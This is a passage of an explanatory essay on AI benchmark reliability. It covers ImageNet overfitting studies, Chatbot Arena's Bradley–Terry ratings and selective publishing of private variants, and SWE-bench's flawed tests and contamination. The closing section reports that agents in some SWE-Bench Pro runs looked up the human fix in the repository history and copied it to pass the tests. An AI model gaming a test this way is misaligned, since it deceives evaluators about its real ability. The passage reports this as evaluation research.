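Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They knew what share of the workers had said that each picture belonged to its category. On a test set built from the pictures with the highest agreement, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet pictures. On the set matched to the original, in which average agreement was lower, models scored 12 points lower than on the original. The researchers had checked the labels in both sets and removed the wrong ones. The choice between clear and less clear pictures thus moved the scores by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst neural networks they tested, leaving out AlexNet and similar models.

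The matched set was much harder even though average agreement was slightly higher on the new pictures (73%) than on the old ones (71%). *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the difference to sampling noise. Only a small group of workers had judged each picture, so some unclear pictures got high agreement by luck, and Recht and colleagues selected them as clear ones. This is regressional Goodhart, the same effect that inflates the score of the best of twenty spam filters. Correcting for it left about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

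Testing on new pictures can't rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the same ranking would appear if tuning had inflated every model's score by a similar amount. Testing for that requires old and new examples from exactly the same source. Kaggle competitions provide them because their public and final scores usually come from random portions of one pool. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

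Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and its contests are much shorter than ImageNet's history, so this is reassuring but indirect evidence about ImageNet. Overfitting does happen in some contests, such as the autism one that Varoquaux describes.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The attack with random answers works because two random lists agree on only half the questions, which gives the attacker many independent chances to get lucky. Real models are much more alike. If two models each got 75% of pictures right and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of the pictures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that ImageNet models agree far more than their accuracies alone would imply.

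This similarity leaves less room for overfitting. If two models give the same answers on nearly all the pictures, their scores can differ by luck only on the few where their answers differ. A thousand similar models therefore offer fewer chances of a lucky result than a thousand unrelated ones. Mania and colleagues prove a tighter version of the error formula that accounts for this.

The explanation fits how researchers work, since they usually start from a published network, change part of it, and train it on the same pictures with much the same method. Recht and colleagues also noticed that their models shared many errors on CIFAR-10, but found little evidence to favor this explanation over the field's Ladder-like habits. Both explanations may be true. Either way, the protection comes from how people happened to use the test, so someone could still deliberately exploit it.

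### Rankings carry over better than scores

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the Kaggle study and the similarity paper, concludes from these results that benchmarks are good at showing which of several models is best, but that the scores don't carry over to other data. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that a statement like "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" isn't scientifically meaningful, because the number depends heavily on which pictures are in the test.

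A ranking is still useful for choosing a good starting point. A hospital that wants to sort X-rays could pick a type of network that does well on ImageNet and train it on its own images, though it would not know in advance how accurate the result would be. Recht and colleagues cite a study by Kornblith and others in which better ImageNet models usually did better on other image datasets after retraining.

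Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested the idea more severely in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different categories, and chose the pictures by their web captions instead of paying people to check them. When they trained the best-known ImageNet networks on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies differed.

A benchmark can also tolerate some wrong labels if only the ranking of models matters. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect just one label per example. The money saved on second labels can pay for more examples.

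Rankings change if the tests are different enough. In the 1990s, an older method called the support vector machine was competitive with neural networks at recognising handwritten digits, which was one reason researchers lost interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, neural networks were clearly better. Nobody has a reliable rule for how similar two tests must be for the ranking to hold. Much of the evidence that rankings hold concerns image recognition and comes from Hardt, Recht and a small circle of their colleagues.

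### Did the tests measure what people said they measured?

All these experiments test whether a result on one set of examples holds on another. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make a different criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They object to treating ImageNet and similar tests as measures of general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They argue that a dataset can't contain everything either, so a high score shows skill at a particular set of pictures and labels, not at "vision" in general.

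Of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition, 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Nobody chose these categories as a representative sample of what people see, and a model can gain several points by getting better at telling terriers apart. TIMIT had a similar bias. Most of its speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white, so a low error rate on it was weak evidence of how well a system would understand everyone else.

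The government and industry sponsors of the research noticed this too. Church and Hestness cite speech researcher Jack Godfrey, who observed that systems did much worse on the tasks these sponsors cared about than on the standard academic tests. Church and Hestness also worry that publication now depends almost entirely on scores, and that there is less interest in why a method works.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that between 2015 and 2020, work within most areas of research became concentrated on fewer datasets, and datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. A few groups' choices of pictures and categories can therefore influence a whole field. Such choices can affect rankings as well as scores. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite evidence that the selection of tasks in a benchmark affects which model comes first.

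Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test can help researchers find better methods even if it doesn't measure vision in general. Networks that got better at ImageNet's odd mixture of dogs and household objects also got better at the very different pictures in ImageNot. This is good evidence that the competition produced more than tricks for ImageNet. But Hardt and the critics agree that it doesn't justify claims that a model recognises images as well as a person does. Those claims depend on the score itself, and a slightly different choice of pictures can change the score by more than ten points.

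### Language models don't share a training set

ImageNet researchers usually trained their models on the same million pictures, so a better score generally meant a better method. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that rankings are stable only when models share the same training data. Developers of language models choose their own training data, much of it from the web, and often keep it secret. That data may include test questions, a problem called contamination. A developer may also publish only the best of many entries.

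Even so, rankings of language models sometimes hold up on new tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared the rankings of 24 entries on public and held-out tasks. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of entries had the same order on both. This is good evidence that the public tasks were not an unusual sample. But both sets contained the same kinds of task, so a model whose developer had prepared it for those kinds would have an advantage on both.

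Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this kind of preparation in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer who knows that the main benchmarks use multiple-choice questions can add many multiple-choice exercises to the training data. The exercises need not come from the test, and adding them isn't cheating, but it makes comparison with a less prepared model misleading, just as a student who has practised past papers may beat an equally able one who hasn't.

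The researchers tested more than 50 models on two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects and one of school mathematics problems. Models released after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant exercises and retested them. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests it came from more practice at the type of task rather than from a better way of building models.

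The form of a question can matter too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its model rankings with those of HELM, a large collection of language model tests. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others where the model had to write an answer that matched the key exactly. This is probably because HELM showed the models worked examples before each question and the new study did not. These figures are rough, since the two sets of results had only three models in common.

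Giving every model the same preparation restores some of what ImageNet's shared training pictures provided. It takes more work than running a test, and outsiders can do it only with models they can train further. It is also more useful to researchers than to customers. Someone choosing a chatbot will use it as the developer released it, so an advantage from extra practice is real for them if the practice was on the kind of work they need done.

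## Chatbot Arena: testing many models and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, avoids the problem of leaked test questions by having its visitors write new ones. A visitor types a question and sees answers from two unnamed language models, chosen by the site, side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. The research organisation LMSYS ran the site at first. The operators later formed a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

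Developers liked the site because it tested models on whatever people wanted to ask, including open-ended requests that multiple-choice tests leave out. It also had no answer key to leak, since visitors' votes decided the result. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that the questions were varied and that visitors mostly agreed with expert raters.

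### From votes to a rating

A model's plain share of wins would depend on how strong its opponents happened to be. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating R and predicts each result from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it about a 91% chance. A program finds the ratings by adjusting them until they make the recorded votes as probable as possible, much as a spam filter finds its weights. A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models that have never met can still be compared if they have faced the same opponents.

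In mid-October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 led the text ranking with 1525 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 1507, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). For a gap of 18 points, the formula gives the leader an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)), or about 53%. The margins of error were 9 and 8 points, so the margin on the gap was about 12. That puts Gemini 4's expected share of votes against Claude Opus 5.5 between 51% and 54%, leaving ties aside.

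### The best of 27

With gaps this small, a little luck can change a model's place. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names, then published only the score of the version they chose. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

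Suppose that Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, and that each score differed from the truth only by independent random error. The chance that any one score is more than two standard errors too high is 2.28%. The chance that at least one of the 27 is that far out is

1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.46

On average, the best of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true score. The first few versions add the most to this gap, which is 1.5 standard errors for ten versions and only 2.2 for fifty. This is a simple form of adaptive overfitting, in which the developer uses the scores only to choose a version.

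After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of √(0.25/3000), or 0.9 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about six points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would therefore be rated about 13 points too high. In the October 2026 ranking, 13 extra points would have tied the tenth model with the second.

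LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to this arithmetic. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, though they report about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers chose. The objection is fair, and LMArena's estimate is the better guide to how much luck alone can add.

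Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't really differ, but a developer who can choose between two such scores will publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in voters' preferences, which more votes would not remove. LMArena considers it a benefit that private testing helps developers find their best model.

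### Votes as training data

Testing more versions also brings in more data. A developer that runs its own model for the site can collect every question visitors send that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. The site also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of them.

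Old questions are useful for training because visitors ask them again. Of the questions Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from the site. They compared the copies' answers to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

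| Share of training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at the site's kind of question but no better at academic ones. LMArena points out that a language model judged these answers, not human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the site's, but a match across existing models doesn't guarantee that human voters would see a similar gain from this training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the data help than of how much they help.

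### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The version of Maverick that people could download was a different one.

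LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to human voters. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". LMArena then ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

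Luck probably doesn't explain so large a fall. Voters seem to have preferred the experimental version, so collecting more votes on it would not have exposed the problem that its score was for a different model from the one people could download. The downloadable Maverick was still fairly strong for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release on an index of other benchmarks, although that list and the Arena's cover different models.

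### Adjusting for style

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* suggests that Meta had tuned the experimental version to give detailed, neatly formatted answers. With Chatbot Arena's style adjustment switched on, that version dropped from second place to fifth.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the adjustment works. The operators add the difference in style between the two answers to the formula that predicts the vote:

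log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The program uses all the votes to estimate γ, the effect of style, together with the models' strengths. If long answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, the formula attributes some of a wordy model's wins to length and lowers its rating. The adjusted rating estimates how the model would do against answers in the same style.

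The operators measured length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each, they divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the others. If two models were otherwise equal, the one whose answer was longer by one standard deviation on this scale would win about 56% of the time. With the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

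The adjustment can also remove real quality. An answer that shows its working is longer and may be better because of it, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate length from quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studies 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better, so the researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

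The formula also covers only the features someone has thought to measure. Voters prefer enthusiastic answers, for example, and this preference can also cause trouble when companies train chatbots on users' approval. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental Maverick did worse once the operators also adjusted for tone and emoji. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two more biases it had found in votes from visitors who were already chatting with a model. These visitors favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

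### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena denied having a secret policy for a few favored companies. In March 2024 it had published its rules on testing unreleased models, and it said any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. Large companies tested more because they built more models, and Cohere itself had tested nine in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also said any advantage from lucky scores soon disappears as new votes come in. However, Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew they could enter several versions.

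LMArena has changed its rules. Its September policy (LMArena, 2025) states that developers may test several versions of a model before release. If a developer has tested a model anonymously, the site now marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. LMArena had first proposed such a label only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once.

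Fresh votes correct a lucky score only gradually if the site pools them with the old ones. If 3,000 early votes overrated a model by 13 points, adding 2,000 fresh ones would reduce the error to about 8 points.

The site also publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Dropping models can distort the ratings because the questions change over time. The share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model dropped early was never tested on the newer mix.

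Another rule, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, deals with the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a public leaderboard score before the full release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model is different, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

Arena has not adopted the main changes Singh and colleagues asked for: publishing every score, including those of private versions, and setting a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time. Developers can still test several anonymous versions, see the results privately and withdraw any versions they don't want.

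### The leaderboard in 2026

The site is now a large business that earns money from companies it ranks. In January, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI companies, and says OpenAI, Google and xAI are among those that use its evaluations to improve their models. Arena has since reported annualised revenue of $100 million and more than 10 million monthly users. It publishes its ranking code and some of the votes, so anyone can check the method, but outsiders can't see the scores that developers keep private.

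The votes are still a better measure of which model is stronger than of whether people are satisfied. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same visitors had become harder to please, much like the graders whose criteria changed as they read more outputs. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often as in 2023.

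*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users rather than how well it handles long tasks with real consequences. Arena has added other measures. An August report by Iran's Mehr News, *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, describes one that verifies checkable claims in the answers. Since June, Arena has also ranked agents by what happens while they work, such as how often users have to correct them.

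These measures can also be flawed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that one of them scored agents on how quickly they recovered after a command failed, so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit. In October 2026 Arena began counting failures per command instead, and many models moved up or down the rankings.

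## SWE-bench: how a coding test stopped measuring coding ability

Grades for computer code can depend less on taste than visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena do, because a second program can run the code and check whether it works. Programmers write such programs, called tests, for most serious software. SWE-bench, a benchmark that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023, uses these tests to grade language models on repairs to real programs.

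### From bug report to graded task

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and a history of changes. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an "issue". Someone who can fix the bug or add the feature sends in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code.

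To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

A model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It must write a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch, then runs tests that failed on the old code to check that the repair works, and tests that passed on it to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

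SWE-bench was much closer to a programmer's job than older coding benchmarks, which mostly asked for a few lines of self-contained code. In 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving only 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write each patch in one go, and the search program that chose which files it saw often found none of the files that needed changing.

Later systems were agents that could search the code, run it and try again. Their scores depended heavily on the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and manages its steps. On an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

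### The 500 tasks of the Verified version

By August 2024 the best systems solved 20% of the full benchmark. OpenAI was using it in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, because a model that can do software work alone may be harder to control. That purpose requires a test that doesn't underrate models, but OpenAI's staff had found tasks that were almost impossible to pass.

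One SWE-bench problem came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was out of date, using the exact words the developers had agreed on while discussing the fix. An agent that fixed the reported problem by making the setting work would wrongly fail the test.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from even one reviewer. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team then chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified.

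GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 16% on the full benchmark. Verified had a larger share of quick tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding score in announcements of new models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the score then spread into sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. It cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. An engineering director who saw "70% on SWE-bench Verified" could easily think the model would fix 70% of the company's bugs.

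### What was wrong with the hardest tasks

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either the remaining tasks were too hard for the models or they were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

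In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One such task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. Type hints are notes in a program that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The person who fixed the issue wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. The issue never mentions the name, so a model that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails with an import error before the tests check the diagrams.

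In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, concerns a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The original pull request fixed three issues with this function. The task describes only one, in which the function misses a root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

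Each of these tasks had got past three reviewers in 2024. The second team knew that a strong model kept failing the tasks, a useful clue that the first team lacked.

The flawed tasks made up a large part of what was left to solve:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 tasks, and 82 / 500 = 16.4%

The best score was 80.9%. If no model could pass a flawed task, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, and the leading model would have had only 13 or 14 more tasks to solve. There may be more flawed tasks among the 362 that the audit didn't cover.

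But models were passing some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. *Claude Mythos system card preview* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, or about 470 of the 500 tasks. Only 418 tasks were not on OpenAI's list of flawed ones, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that were. A model can sometimes guess an unstated name from the habits of a project's programmers, and it can also remember the answer.

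### How to tell whether a model has seen the answers

SWE-bench's tasks, discussions and fixes are public, and AI companies train models on public code. When OpenAI launched Verified, it warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training. The clearest sign of this contamination came from GPT-5.2's written reasoning on a task from Django, a tool for building websites. The task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 correctly noted that such a setting had been added around version 4.1 of Django. A programmer who knew Django well might remember this too, but the task was meant to test whether a model could work from the issue and the code.

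To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, human fix and tests for every task, and had it spend up to 15 turns trying to get three other models to reveal the details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced at least part of some fixes. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change from a fragment of one description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview recited a task's description and fix from only the task's identification number.

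These examples show that the models had seen the material, but not how much it raised their scores. Two of the fixes that OpenAI reproduces are so small that a strong model would probably have found them anyway. One adds two lines, and the other changes the ending of two search patterns. Memory should help most on tasks like the pylint one, where the tests require a name that isn't in the issue. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but doesn't say by how much.

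Researchers can also compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training data ends. Jimenez and colleagues did this early on by splitting the tasks at the start of 2023. When shown the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The researchers took the small difference as a good sign, but with so few tasks solved, they could have missed a considerable effect. GPT-4 solved 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but they had tested it on only a quarter of the benchmark.

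A third method compares performance on problems that closely resemble the training data with performance on problems that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the two groups on older coding benchmarks. Some of that gap may exist because common kinds of problems are easier.

Anthropic instead screened Mythos Preview's patches by having a Claude model estimate the probability that each one was memorised. The screen counted copied code and distinctive comments as evidence but ignored overlaps that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic concluded that memorisation didn't explain Mythos Preview's improvement. This kind of screen is good at catching copied passages, but it could miss a patch where the model had memorised only a function's name and written the rest itself, because little of the text would be copied.

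OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other companies to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. Whatever the motive, anyone can confirm the pylint and sympy faults in the public code. But OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recompute scores without the flawed tasks.

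### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

The audit was mostly about good patches that failed. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study that looked for bad patches that passed. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, as if deciding whether to merge them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and covered 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

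The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted 68% of them, even though the projects had merged every one. Maintainers differ in what they will accept, so METR treated 68% as the most a patch writer could expect. It divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. It also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

On average, the test scores were 24.2 points higher than these adjusted acceptance scores. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. If A is the percentage of tasks on which the patch passed the tests and M is the percentage on which maintainers accepted it, then

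A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2

which gives an A of about 58 and an M of about 23. In other words, maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the agents' patches that had passed every test, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points by the usual formula, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its error estimates. Recalculating with baselines of 55% and 81% gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the published standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

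Some of the rejected patches passed the tests even though they didn't fix the issue or broke something the tests didn't cover. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench was never presented as a test of style, but style matters to maintainers because they have to work with the code for years.

This affected the models' ranking as well as their scores. METR estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5's estimate was 39 minutes based on the tests but only 2 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 31 minutes to 6. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench has few long tasks, but METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

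The study's main limitation is that the agents had no chance to revise their patches. Human contributors usually revise theirs after a maintainer comments, and the human fixes in the study were the final, merged versions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It expects that better instructions would remove many of the complaints about style.

Unlike in ordinary reviews, maintainers also couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. They might also have recognised some of the human fixes. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, a testing tool, where one maintainer did all the reviewing and may have been strict. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

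METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When it counted only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. This estimate is too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing.

### Why METR found so few false fails

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch, whereas OpenAI found 59.4% of tasks faulty.

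OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is one of the main reasons a strong model would keep failing. METR's 27 issues came from a pilot and a later check, and nobody chose them for being hard. OpenAI's sample should therefore contain a much higher share of faulty tests than METR's.

OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task could reject good solutions, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed patch was good. For example, a patch for the pylint task can have the wrong function name and also draw the diagrams incorrectly, in which case it isn't a false fail even though the task is flawed.

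The figures are compatible even without these differences. One case in 27 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%, and that range includes 16.4%, the share of the benchmark made up by the 82 tasks OpenAI judged flawed. METR's check was too small to justify much confidence that false fails are rare.

### SWE-Bench Pro lasts five months

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, released in September 2025 by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The benchmark's designers had tried to prevent both of Verified's problems. To limit contamination, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*) took public code only from projects with "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute altered versions to share them on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, though anyone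 could still copy it from the internet. They published 731 tasks, kept 858 from other projects secret to check for overfitting later, and built 276 more from the private code of startups.

To keep correct solutions from failing the tests, people rewrote the task descriptions, listed the requirements the tests would check, and named the functions the tests would call. The tasks were also larger, with human-written fixes averaging 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original benchmark.

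GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private tasks from startups. Contamination could explain the gap, but the two sets came from different projects, so the private tasks may also have been harder.

Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, when GPT-5.5 was at 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. The rise overstates how much the models improved, because Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at about the start of that period. The scaffold and limits on an agent's steps probably account for part of the difference. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, saw scores on Verified rise significantly when it upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

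By then Datacurve, a startup, had published a critical audit of Pro along with its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten versions of leading models on them three times each, and had a language model judge the patches. VentureBeat reported in May that the audit found Pro's tests accepted a wrong solution in 8.5% of cases and rejected a right one in 24%, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve gains if people believe these numbers, no human checked the verdicts, and 30 tasks is a small sample. But the flaw in one of its examples is familiar from the pylint task. The tests tried to import a helper function that existed only in the original programmer's solution.

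Datacurve also found that some agents had been reading the answers during the test. Pro's test environment contained the project's full GitHub history, including the human fix. In more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the agent looked up the fix and copied it. This accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it. Unlike contamination, this kind of leak is easy to close. Epoch AI's testers delete all history after the date of the issue and block internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

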